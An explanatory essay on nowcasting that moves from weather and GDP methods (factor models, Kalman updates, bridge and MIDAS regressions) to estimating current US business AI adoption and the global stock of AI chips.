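# Nowcasting AI adoption, compute and capabilities

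## How nowcasting works, from weather to GDP

Nowcasting, a contraction of "now" and "forecasting", means estimating a quantity's present or very recent value before its full measurement is available. Meteorologists used it first, for the next few hours of weather. Economists adopted it in the 2000s, mostly to estimate the current quarter's growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output. Researchers now make similar estimates of how many people and firms use artificial intelligence, how much computing hardware exists for it, and how capable the best models are. Each nowcast estimates a target, which is measured slowly or not observed at all, from indicators, which are related series available sooner or more often.

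A nowcast differs from a forecast in the period it describes. Hopp, Fu and Peltola (2022), in *Feasibility of nowcasting SDG indicators*, reserve the word for periods that have ended or are still running. The events have happened, or are happening, and only the reporting is late. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025), in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*, give the example of an epidemic, in which health authorities must plan for everyone infected but can see only the people whom doctors have diagnosed. Some evidence about the period itself therefore already exists. Extrapolating a trend uses none of it. An extrapolation carries the target's own past forward, for instance by assuming that growth this quarter will equal average past growth, and it gives the same answer whether or not half the country's factories closed last month. (The line between nowcast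 and forecast does blur at the start of a quarter, when almost no data about that quarter exist yet.)

In meteorology, nowcasting has a fairly narrow meaning. Schmid, Wang and Harou (2019), in *Nowcasting Guidelines*, trace the term to Keith Browning, who in 1981 defined it as a detailed description of the current weather together with a prediction of changes over a few hours. A working group of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) later set the limit at six hours ahead, though WMO's *Definitions of Meteorological Forecasting Ranges* sets it at two. To nowcast rain, forecasters typically compare successive radar images, estimate how each patch of rain is moving, and project the pattern forward. This is also extrapolation, but from conditions the radar observed minutes ago. Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues (2012), in *Nowcasting with Daily Data*, note that weather forecasters know what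 the weather is today, while economists have to forecast the present and even the recent past.

### The jagged edge

Economists nowcast GDP because the official figures arrive late. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) puts the publication lag, the time between the end of a quarter and the release of its figure, at about a month in the United States and the United Kingdom, and two to three weeks longer in the euro area. Eurostat now publishes a preliminary flash estimate for the euro area after around 30 days (*GDP up by 0.3% in both the euro area and the EU*). Even so, a central bank that meets in the middle of a quarter has to wait two or three months for an official figure for that quarter.

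Other data arrive in the meantime, each series on its own schedule. Business surveys usually come out within the month they describe. Most "hard" US data, such as employment and industrial production, come out the month after, and a few series take two months. On 20 May, a forecaster might have a survey for May, employment and industrial production for April, and some other series only up to March. In a table with a row for each month and a column for each series, the columns would end at different rows. Economists call this the jagged edge (or ragged edge). A forecaster could remove it by cutting every series back to March, but that would discard the newest data, which nowcasting is meant to use.

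In *Nowcasting* (2007; journal version 2008), Giannone, Reichlin and Small built the method that made the jagged edge manageable. They used about 200 monthly US series, roughly those that Federal Reserve staff watch, published in 35 separate releases each month. The series cover output, jobs, prices, money, credit, surveys and financial markets. The data started in 1982, so by the end of 2004 they included only about 90 quarters of GDP growth. An ordinary regression cannot estimate 200 coefficients from 90 observations, so they assumed that most of the series move together because a few common forces drive them all.

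### The dynamic factor model

A model of this kind, a dynamic factor model, has two equations:

$$x_t = \Lambda f_t + e_t$$

$$f_t = A f_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $t$ counts months, and $x_t$ is the list of all indicator values in month $t$, put on a common scale. $f_t$ is a much shorter list of unobserved factors (Giannone and colleagues used two), which one can think of as the state of the economy that month. $\Lambda$ is a table of loadings, with one row for each indicator and one column for each factor. Each loading measures how strongly an indicator responds to a factor. $e_t$ is the part of each indicator that the factors do not explain, which might come from, for example, measurement error, a strike in one industry or a late Easter. In the second equation, $A$ is a table of coefficients that relates this month's factors to last month's, and $u_t$ is the new shock to the factors.

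Giannone and colleagues estimated the model in two steps. They first cut the panel back to the last month for which every series had a value, but only to estimate the parameters. On that complete block they computed principal components, the weighted averages of the series that reproduce as much of their joint movement as possible. They used these as provisional factors and ran simple regressions on them to estimate $\Lambda$, $A$ and the size of the noise in each series. They then held those numbers fixed, went back to the full panel with its jagged edge, and re-estimated the factors with the Kalman smoother. It builds on the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of an unobserved quantity as each new, noisy observation arrives, and also goes back to improve the estimates for earlier months. Finally, they ran an ordinary regression of quarterly GDP growth on the factors, with three coefficients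 to estimate instead of about 200.

Giannone and colleagues handle missing entries simply, by setting the noise variance of any unpublished figure to infinity. An observation with infinite noise carries no information, so the filter gives it zero weight and relies on the published figures and the second equation.

A single update with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that, before today's release, the estimate of growth is 2.0 with a variance of 1.0. An indicator that measures growth directly, but with a noise variance of 0.25, now comes in at 3.0. The filter computes the weight

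$$K = \frac{1.0}{1.0 + 0.25} = 0.8,$$

which is the uncertainty in the old estimate as a share of the total. The news is the release minus the model's prediction for it, here $3.0 - 2.0 = 1.0$. The new estimate is $2.0 + 0.8 \times 1.0 = 2.8$, and its variance is $(1 - 0.8) \times 1.0 = 0.2$. With an infinite noise variance, $K$ would be zero and the estimate would stay at 2.0.

If another indicator of the same quality arrives a week later, also reading 3.0, its weight is only $0.2/(0.2 + 0.25)$, or about 0.44, and the news is 0.2. The estimate rises to about 2.89 and the variance falls to about 0.11. The two indicators were equally good and had very different effects only because of the order in which they came out. The readings do not affect the variance, so the stated uncertainty is correct only if the model is. If the first indicator had come in at 30 instead of 3.0, the filter would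 still have given a variance of 0.2.

In the full model, every release contains many series, and the change in the nowcast is a weighted sum of the news in each. A strong jobs report therefore lowers the nowcast if the model predicted a stronger one. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes worked examples. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025) follows twelve successive estimates of euro area growth for the third quarter of 2025. The estimates moved between 0.2% and 0.3% and ended just below 0.2%, close to the first official figure. The largest changes came in mid-August and mid-October, when industrial production fell short of the models' predictions. An upward change in September came from revisions to past production data.

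### What timely data are worth

To measure the value of each release, Giannone and colleagues replayed the quarters from 1995 to 2004, adding the data in the order of a typical month. The block of releases with the largest effect contained the Philadelphia Fed's survey of businesses, the first release of the month with data about that same month. Industrial production, a much more direct measure of output, added almost nothing because it arrived after other series that move with it. Business sentiment is probably not a better guide to GDP than factory output. In an earlier version of the work, *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (2005), Giannone, Reichlin and Small separated the effect of a release's timing from that of its content. Once they controlled for timing, the effect of the hard data became sizeable.

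The gains were confined to a short window. In the first month of a quarter the factor model did worse than a naive rule of constant growth, and it moved ahead only with the employment report at the start of the second month. For later quarters, neither the model nor the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of private economists, beat the naive rule. (The paper also reports uncertainty computed from the model's own equations, which falls throughout the quarter. That is close to automatic, since extra data cannot raise the variance in a model one takes to be correct, so the out-of-sample errors are the better evidence.)

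### Bridge equations and MIDAS

Central banks had simpler tools before factor models, and many still use them. A bridge equation is a regression of quarterly GDP growth on a few indicators, with monthly data averaged or summed to quarters:

$$y_t = \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i X_{i,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is GDP growth in quarter $t$, $X_{i,t}$ is the quarterly value of indicator $i$, $\alpha$ and the $\beta_i$ are coefficients, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. In the middle of a quarter some months of $X_{i,t}$ are missing, so the forecaster fills them in with a separate auxiliary model, often one that uses only the indicator's own past.

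Averaging the months discards information about timing. A jump in retail sales in the last month of a quarter may mean something different from a jump in the first. Mixed-frequency regression, or MIDAS (for "mixed data sampling"), keeps the months apart. Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov, in *The MIDAS Touch*, introduced it in 2004, and the early work dealt largely with financial volatility. For one monthly indicator and a quarterly target, the regression is

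$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_k \, x_{t-k/3} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(\theta_1 k + \theta_2 k^2)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \exp(\theta_1 j + \theta_2 j^2)}$$

Here $x_{t-k/3}$ is the indicator's value $k$ months before the end of quarter $t$, $K$ is the number of months included, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\beta_1$ is the overall effect of the indicator. The weights $w_k$ add up to one, and two parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, determine their pattern. With a year of monthly data, a regression with unrestricted weights would need twelve slope coefficients, while MIDAS needs three parameters ($\beta_1$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$), and would still need only three with sixty days of daily data. If both $\theta$s are zero, all the weights are equal and the formula reduces to a plain average, much as in a bridge equation. A forecaster who has data for only the quarter's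 first month can start the sum at that month and re-estimate, without an auxiliary model.

The choice among the three depends on the data and on what the user wants from the estimate. A bridge equation suits a target with a few obvious components and an audience that wants to see them. The ECB keeps its bridge equations for roughly these reasons, and because it found them more accurate than the alternatives. MIDAS suits cases where one or two daily or weekly indicators provide most of the information and their timing within the quarter matters. It handles many lags well but not many indicators, because each new indicator adds its own slope and weights. Researchers who want to use dozens of indicators add a penalty that shrinks most of the coefficients towards zero. The factor model is most useful with a large panel of indicators released at different times. *Explainable Machine Learning for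 Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025) adds that the common movement in the data should be dominant and reasonably stable, and that machine learning has more to offer where relationships are non-linear or keep shifting.

Bańbura and colleagues also object that bridge and MIDAS equations, which they call "partial" models, predict GDP but not the indicators, so they provide no expectation against which to measure the news in a release. This objection is weaker now because forecasters combine partial models with other kinds in practice. The ECB's current system uses two bridge equations whose inputs come from dynamic factor models and vector autoregressions (systems in which each series depends on the past values of every series), and it produces a news breakdown.

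### Testing on past vintages

A fair test of a nowcasting method must use, for each past date, only the numbers published by then, both to estimate the model's parameters and to produce the nowcast. Statistical agencies revise most economic series, sometimes for years, so the figure for March 2008 in today's database may be far from the one available in April 2008. The test therefore uses vintages, which are datasets exactly as they stood on given dates.

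Testing a model on today's revised data usually makes it look more accurate than it would have been, because the data include corrections that no one had at the time. The 1995–2004 test described above had this weakness. It was a "pseudo" real-time test, which reproduced the pattern of missing entries but used data collected in March 2005. *Real-Time Nowcasting of GDP* (Liebermann, 2010) reran the method on true vintages of 59 US series from October 2000 to June 2010. The method still performed well. By the end of a quarter, the factor model's mean squared error was about a third of that of a simple autoregression, which predicts growth from past growth only. The model also tracked the 2008–09 collapse well.

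Liebermann also ran the comparison with revised data, and the result depended on which GDP figures were the target. Revised indicators gave smaller errors on average when the target was revised GDP. When it was GDP as first reported, they helped early in the quarter, but the original data did better from the third month. This makes some sense, because the agency compiles its early GDP estimates from the same unrevised data. Anyone testing a nowcast therefore has to specify which GDP figure it is meant to match.

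The choice of test period can matter as much. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested a bridge model with eleven US indicators from 2012 to 2024, using only the data available at the time. For GDP, the model did not beat a running average of past growth. The result may differ from Liebermann's because the panel had no surveys, which help most early in a quarter, and because the test excluded the two most volatile quarters of the pandemic. A constant-growth forecast is hard to beat in calm years, and most of the benefit of nowcasting comes at turning points.

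Their main subject was a newer way for a test to make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Some forecasters now have language models read central bank documents, and a model trained on text from 2023 may have memorized that inflation rose in 2022. When given only a date, six of the seven modern models they tested reproduced past GDP outcomes better than a model whose training text stopped before the outcome. Using vintage data does not fix this, because the model has already seen the outcomes in training. One remedy is to test only on figures that have not been released yet. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four language models with web search estimate sixteen US indicators every hour before their official release, for releases from December 2025 to May 2026. The best of them, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists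 on a score that weights each indicator by its effect on share prices. The models did better than the consensus on production and housing and worse on inflation.

The most useful recent comparison of the established methods comes from the ECB. Eraslan and colleagues tested its old bridge equations, its new ones, the staff's own projections and a quantile regression forest, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees and gives a range as well as a central estimate. They used data vintages wherever they existed. From early 2022 to mid-2025 the new equations were more accurate than the old, and the staff projections, which include human judgement, were more accurate than either. The forest was less accurate than the new equations at the start of each quarter but more accurate by the end. However, the period covers only fourteen quarters, all of them unusual, and the rankings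 change when other periods are used. Before the pandemic the old equations had done better than the new ones, and in a sample starting in 2017 the forest was slightly worse. *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* (2026) also found no single dominant model for GDP growth.

### What a target needs

Only some slow statistics can be nowcast. Hopp and colleagues, who work for the United Nations' trade and development body, first require that someone already produces the target statistic, since a model has to learn from past values. They also require that the target has a history long enough to train a model, and that related indicators come out sooner. GDP easily meets both of these conditions, with decades of quarterly figures and dozens of monthly series that move with it.

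They applied these conditions to 362 indicators and sub-indicators of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, most of them annual figures with lags of one to three years. They judged 150 highly likely to be suitable, 87 likely and 125 unsuitable. The ratings come from a desk review rather than working models. The review had also already excluded every indicator that countries do not report regularly, so the share of all official targets that would pass is lower.

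A model with more coefficients to estimate needs a longer history. Ninety quarters were too few for 200 coefficients but plenty for three. Most data series about AI are only a few years old, and their definitions often change partway, so there is very little to train on. An analyst can still combine indicators as in the worked update above, giving more weight to the less noisy ones. But the analyst has to set the noise variances by judgement, because there are few past outcomes to check them against.

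## Estimating how many people and firms use AI now

The first step is to choose what to measure, because "how many use AI" can mean at least three things: the share of firms that use it, the share of workers who use it, or the share of workers whose employer uses it. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its employees use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers work for a firm that uses it.

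Published US estimates of AI use differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three surveys from late 2025. In the Census Bureau's business survey, about 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals every quarter, about 41% of workers used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) for work. The third figure, 78%, came from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives.

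### What the 78% counts

The 78% from the executive survey is weighted by employment, so a firm with 5,000 staff counts a thousand times as much as a firm with five. As Allen explains, it estimates the share of the labour force that works at firms using AI. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the NBER's summary of the survey, instead describes it as the share of US businesses that use AI. Allen treats the number as an upper bound on access to AI at work because it includes everyone employed at a firm that uses AI, even those who never use it themselves. For large language models alone, the figure was 54%.

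Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues weighted the Census answers for November 2025 to January 2026 this way, which raised the rate from 18% to 32%. That is still 46 points below the 78% figure, which is also weighted by employment and covers nearly the same months. In an interview for the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), John Haltiwanger, one of the paper's authors, attributed the remaining gap mostly to the mix of firms. Among larger firms in sectors that use AI heavily, such as information and professional services, he and his colleagues found rates of 50% to 70% in the Census data. He said that this mix resembled the one in the executive surveys. If so, those surveys describe larger firms in these sectors better than they describe the whole economy.

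The surveys also differ in their questions and respondents. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the last two weeks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 78% figure, asked executives about current use by application, such as text generation or data processing with machine learning. Naming applications probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. Executives may know more about their company than whoever fills in a Census form, but Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report AI use. About 10–11% of Census respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025, and the Bureau keeps them in the total. Leaving them out would raise the 18% only to about 20%.

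The Census figures may be too low. In the Census data, firms where workers used AI for work tasks had 41% of employment. If 41% of all workers use generative AI, as the household survey found, then nearly everyone at those firms would have to be using it. The two surveys cover slightly different people (the Census survey leaves out government, farms and the self-employed without staff), but this probably isn't enough to explain why the two figures match. Either many Census respondents don't know what their colleagues do, or individuals overstate their own use.

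Surveys of individuals disagree too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, known as the Adoption Monitor, collects them on one page. It shows that 62% of individuals in the US used generative AI at work or at home in May 2026, though only about a quarter of users did so daily. Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey show use at work rising towards 50%, while a third survey, by Hartley and colleagues, shows it declining. The Monitor displays these series side by side without combining them into one estimate, so it is more a collection of indicators than a nowcast.

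### A slow target and a fast indicator

The target for nowcasting the share of firms that use AI is an annual figure from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Across members with data, 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. The 2025 rate was 52.0% for large firms and 17.4% for small ones.

The US Census Bureau also runs an annual business survey, but its published results often describe a period two years earlier (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*). In September 2023 the Bureau therefore added two AI questions to a faster survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, whose results come out within two weeks of collection. One question covers use in the last two weeks, and the other covers expected use in the next six months.

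The Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides it into six panels of roughly 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questions every twelve weeks. About 16% of businesses responded in the first months when the Bureau asked about AI, but only around 10% did in the winter of 2025–26. The Bureau weights the answers to correct for nonresponse, but some bias will remain if firms that use AI are more or less willing to answer than similar firms that don't.

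Unlike many Census surveys, this one does not sample large businesses more heavily than small ones. Allen reports about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025, of which 2.2%, or around 440, came from firms with at least 250 employees. If 30% of those firms use AI, simple random sampling would give a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a single reading for large firms is weak evidence of a change of one or two points.

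*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results. The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, and the firms' answers implied that it would reach about 6.6% by early autumn. This was too high. The rate in September 2024 was about 5.7%, based on Allen's report that it grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, over the following year.

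Later expectations were more accurate. At the start of 2025 around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did. Nathan Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found that firms also anticipated the faster growth of early 2025. In November 2025, when 17.3% of firms used AI, they expected an increase of about 4 points in six months. The rate in mid-May was 20.6%, slightly less than expected. More recent expectations have been too low. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months in the surveys up to early May 2026. By early October, 24.6% did. Expectations are therefore a useful indicator, with errors of about a point or two in either direction.

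The newest reading is 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, from a table of Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Single readings are noisy. In early February the rate appeared to drop from 18.9% to 17.5%, then returned to 18.9% a month later. Averaging six surveys removes most of this noise and includes each panel once, but the average is somewhat out of date. The average for the six surveys up to 4 October was 23.3%, while the last survey alone gave 24.6%, because the middle of that period was the end of August.

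### Joining the series across the 2025 break

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". Ramp, a financial software company that publishes its own AI adoption index, argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the old question was vague for software companies and missed work in finance, sales and customer service.

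The change in the question makes the series easy to misread. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, published in November 2025, reported an employment-weighted rate of 11% and falling under the old question. Within weeks, the rate under the new question was 32%. Someone who compared the two figures without adjusting for the change would conclude that AI use had tripled.

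To join the series, an analyst has to separate the effect of the wording from real growth during the gap. The old series ended on 5 October at about 10%, and the first new reading, for the two weeks to 16 November, was 17.3%. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted a trend of 4.4 points a year to the last part of the old series. If that growth continued for the six weeks in between, the old question would have given

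$$10 + 4.4 \times \frac{6}{52} \approx 10.5$$

in mid-November. Real growth therefore explains about 0.5 points of the jump and the new wording about 6.8. The remaining choice is how to apply this to earlier years. One option is to multiply the old figures by 17.3/10.5, or about 1.65. The other is to add 6.8 points to each of them.

| Method | September 2023 | September 2024 | November 2026 | Growth since September 2023 |
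|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.7% | 5.7% | 25.0% | 6.8 times |
| Multiply by 1.65 | 6.1% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 4.1 times |
| Add 6.8 points | 10.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 2.4 times |

Multiplying assumes that AI use outside production always grew in step with use in production. Adding assumes that use outside production was already at its 2025 level in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, which seems unlikely. But the sector figures in Allen do not support a single multiplier. The new wording raised the rate by 47% in professional services, where it was already high, and by 159% in manufacturing, where it was low. The increases in percentage points were much closer, at 10.6 and 7.5. If low rates in the past behaved like low rates across sectors, the right multiplier for 2023 was larger than 1.65. The truth therefore probably lies between the two adjusted rows, and growth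 since 2023 should be given as a range of roughly 2.4 to 4.1 times.

The series has since changed a second time. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, noticed that from 19 October 2026 the questionnaire uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", following an executive order. The rate had been rising by about 0.3 points per survey, so the trend implied 24.9% for the first survey with the new term. The result was 24.2%. The news, meaning the result minus the forecast, was therefore −0.7 points, well within the usual noise, and the next reading of 25.0% was almost back on the trend. So far there is no clear sign that the new term has changed the answers.

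### Reweighting firm rates by employment

The second adjustment converts the share of firms that use AI into the share of employment at those firms. It multiplies the rate in each size class by the class's share of employment and adds up the results. The population shares in the table below come from Allen, and the rates come from Willison, who averaged the six Census surveys up to 4 October 2026. The Census Bureau divides the smallest class into four, with rates between 21.1% and 23.8%, and the table uses their simple average.

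| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

With the firm shares as weights, the overall rate is 23.1%, close to the published average of 23.3% for the same surveys, so the inputs appear to be consistent. With the employment shares it is

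$$0.266 \times 22.6 + 0.076 \times 27.9 + 0.097 \times 33.5 + 0.562 \times 40.7 \approx 34\%.$$

The 34% estimate is almost certainly too low, because it applies the same rate to every company in the top size class, whether it has 300 staff or 300,000. More than half of all employment is in that class, and the largest companies in it use AI more. The earlier Census figures give a rough check on this. In February 2026 the average rate was around 30% for the top class and lower for the others, so the same method would have given at most about 30% for that winter. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses data for individual firms, reports 32%. If the ratio in that paper (32 to 18) still held in autumn 2026, the employment-weighted rate would now be about 41%. I put more weight on this figure than on 34%, but it depends on large firms having kept the same lead.

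### Payment records and usage data

Payment records arrive faster than surveys and do not rely on self-reporting. Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards and expense software, counts how many of its business customers pay for AI products. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half did in September 2026. The Census rate that month was about 24%.

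Part of the gap arises because businesses that choose Ramp are not a random sample of US firms and may well be quicker to buy new software. But the index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, as the FRED Blog notes, and this pushes the number down. The level of the index is therefore a poor estimate of national adoption.

Changes in the index are more useful because it has no survey question to reword, so it remains comparable across November 2025, when the Census wording changed. The FRED Blog describes a steady rise in the index since the jump that followed ChatGPT's launch, which is consistent with the view that most of the Census jump came from the new wording. But changes in the index can also mislead. A firm that moves from a free chatbot to a paid one looks like a new adopter, and one that drops a subscription because its office software now includes AI looks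 like it has stopped using AI.

Reweighting could remove some of the selection bias. The Richmond Fed weights its survey of chief financial officers to match the Census distribution of firms by sector and size, as its *AI Survey Appendix* describes. Such weights would correct for the overrepresentation of technology companies in payment data, but not for differences between Ramp's customers and similar firms that bank elsewhere.

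AI companies could in principle see use of their own products almost immediately. The best-known published data of this kind are in the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies samples of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by type of work. These data help show what people use AI for, which yes-or-no surveys mostly miss. They are much weaker evidence of how many people use it, because they count conversations rather than people and cover only one company's users. Market shares also change quickly. In Ramp's data, OpenAI's share of businesses levelled off late in 2025, while Anthropic's rose sharply in early 2026 and overtook it. An analyst with only Anthropic's data would have overestimated the growth of AI use in that period, and one with only OpenAI's would have underestimated it.

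### Formal models

None of these estimates of AI adoption comes from a dynamic factor model or a MIDAS regression. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank ask executives directly, with samples of 1,100, 2,000 and 2,700 firms, according to slides from the Bank of England. The OECD's 2024 Digital Economy Outlook does include a formal nowcast based on Google searches, but it estimates growth in the information and communication technology sector. National accounts record that sector's output, whereas the OECD's adoption rate has only three annual values here, too few even for a bridge equation.

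An analyst can still do a very crude version by hand. The US rate rose about 45%, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% a year later. If the OECD rate grew as fast, it would go from 20.2% in 2025 to about 29% in 2026. But in the previous year the OECD rate grew by only 42% while the US rate grew by 68%, a ratio of about 0.62. If that ratio held, the OECD rate would reach about 26% in 2026. With only one past outcome to compare, the analyst has little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

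## Estimating the current stock of AI chips and who uses it

No statistical agency publishes a count of AI chips, and the companies that design them rarely disclose how many they sell. The main public substitute is *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research group Epoch AI estimates sales from company accounts, price reports and executives' remarks. Unlike GDP nowcasters, who can later check their estimates against official figures, Epoch has only a few company disclosures to check against.

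The stock of AI chips can mean chips sold or chips installed. A chip counts as sold once its designer records the revenue, which may happen when it reaches a server assembler. It counts as installed once it is running in a data center, often months later. A chip's owner is usually a cloud company such as Microsoft, but its user may be another company, such as OpenAI. Epoch starts from sales because listed companies report revenue every quarter.

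### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller, splits its data center revenue into networking equipment and "compute", which is mostly chips and the servers around them. Compute has made up 80–85% of the total in recent years. Epoch AI takes off another 1–5% for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip types, mostly on the basis of what Nvidia tells investors. For each type, the calculation is

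$$N = \frac{R \times s}{p}, \qquad C = N \times \frac{q}{1979}$$

where $R$ is hardware revenue, $s$ is the chip's share of it, $p$ is its average price and $N$ is the number sold. The chip's peak speed, $q$, is in trillions of 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of 1,979, so $C$ is capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e).

Estimates of total computing capacity depend heavily on the split between chip types. In spring 2025 Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the H20, a slow chip designed to comply with US export limits on China. At Epoch's central estimate of about $11,400 per chip, that is about 400,000 chips. Each has about 15% of an H100's capacity, so together they provide about 60,000 H100e. The same money spent on GB200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, would have bought more than 300,000 H100e.

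Prices are the weakest input because Nvidia does not publish them. Epoch estimates them from analysts, press reports and production costs, putting the GB200 at $33,000–42,000 and its successor, the GB300, at $38,000–49,000. To account for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch repeatedly draws a random value for each one from its range, then reports the median result with a 90% interval. Most intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the median. Epoch does not use a regression because there is no past series of true chip counts to fit one to.

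Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in January, April, July and October. To get calendar quarters, Epoch assumes that sales run at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. (This is a simple way to handle mixed-frequency data, and it is slightly wrong whenever sales are growing.)

H100e is also a theoretical measure. Epoch AI notes that memory and software affect how useful a chip is, and that the conversion works best for training models, where raw computing speed is usually the limit. The choice of measure can make a large difference. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

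### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, so Epoch starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in 2024, of which 65–70% came from custom processors. After subtracting about $1 billion of revenue from Meta, Epoch attributes $7–7.5 billion to Google. Epoch estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to an estimate of what the chip costs to make. For example, a chip that costs $5,000 to make and is sold at a 60% margin has a price of $5{,}000/(1-0.6) = \$12{,}500$. Epoch's median price for the TPU v7 is $12,000, but one research firm put it at $8,000. At that lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

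The subtraction has become harder since 2024. Broadcom now also ships TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

Amazon provided one of the few real tests of these estimates. In January 2026, Epoch put the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, extrapolating from two large data centers and guesses about their share of the total. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it was just over 1.4 million. Epoch's estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number, more than the factor of 1.5 that its intervals typically allow. Epoch now uses Amazon's number.

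For Huawei, Epoch combines other analysts' counts to estimate that the company produced about 200,000 Ascend 910B and 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025, equal to 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. This interval seems too narrow because it leaves little room for error in the higher count Epoch prefers, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Preferring that count is reasonable because it is much more detailed, but other estimates are far lower. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each chip, which would be only about 390,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 chips in total, though it may cover only those made entirely within China.

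### Checking the model against Nvidia's disclosure

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said how many chips the company had sold outside China through October. For the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), Huang's figure was 4 million and Epoch's model gave 4.3 million. For Blackwell, Huang's figure was 3 million and the model gave 2.54 million, about 15% less. (Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells, but it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.)

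Epoch suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Its Blackwell prices may also be slightly too high, perhaps because it used GB200 and GB300 system prices, while some customers bought cheaper versions. These errors almost cancel in the number of chips, at 6.84 million against 7 million, but at about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, the model's total computing capacity is about 7% too low.

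The Hopper result is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it looks, because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's statement. Epoch also found a bug that had made the code use higher prices than intended in those years, which lowered the chip count. The Blackwell comparison is better evidence.

### The latest total and its growth

Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales of AI chips reached about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, with more than 10 million sold that year. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which Epoch published in January 2026, gave an earlier estimate of more than 15 million in total.

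Epoch AI's newest growth estimate, from 29 October 2026, is that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarizes an earlier Epoch estimate of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, or a doubling every six to eight months. The earlier rate describes total capacity since 2022, including the 2023 surge, while the newer one describes quarterly additions since 2024, so the difference between them is not a measure of a slowdown.

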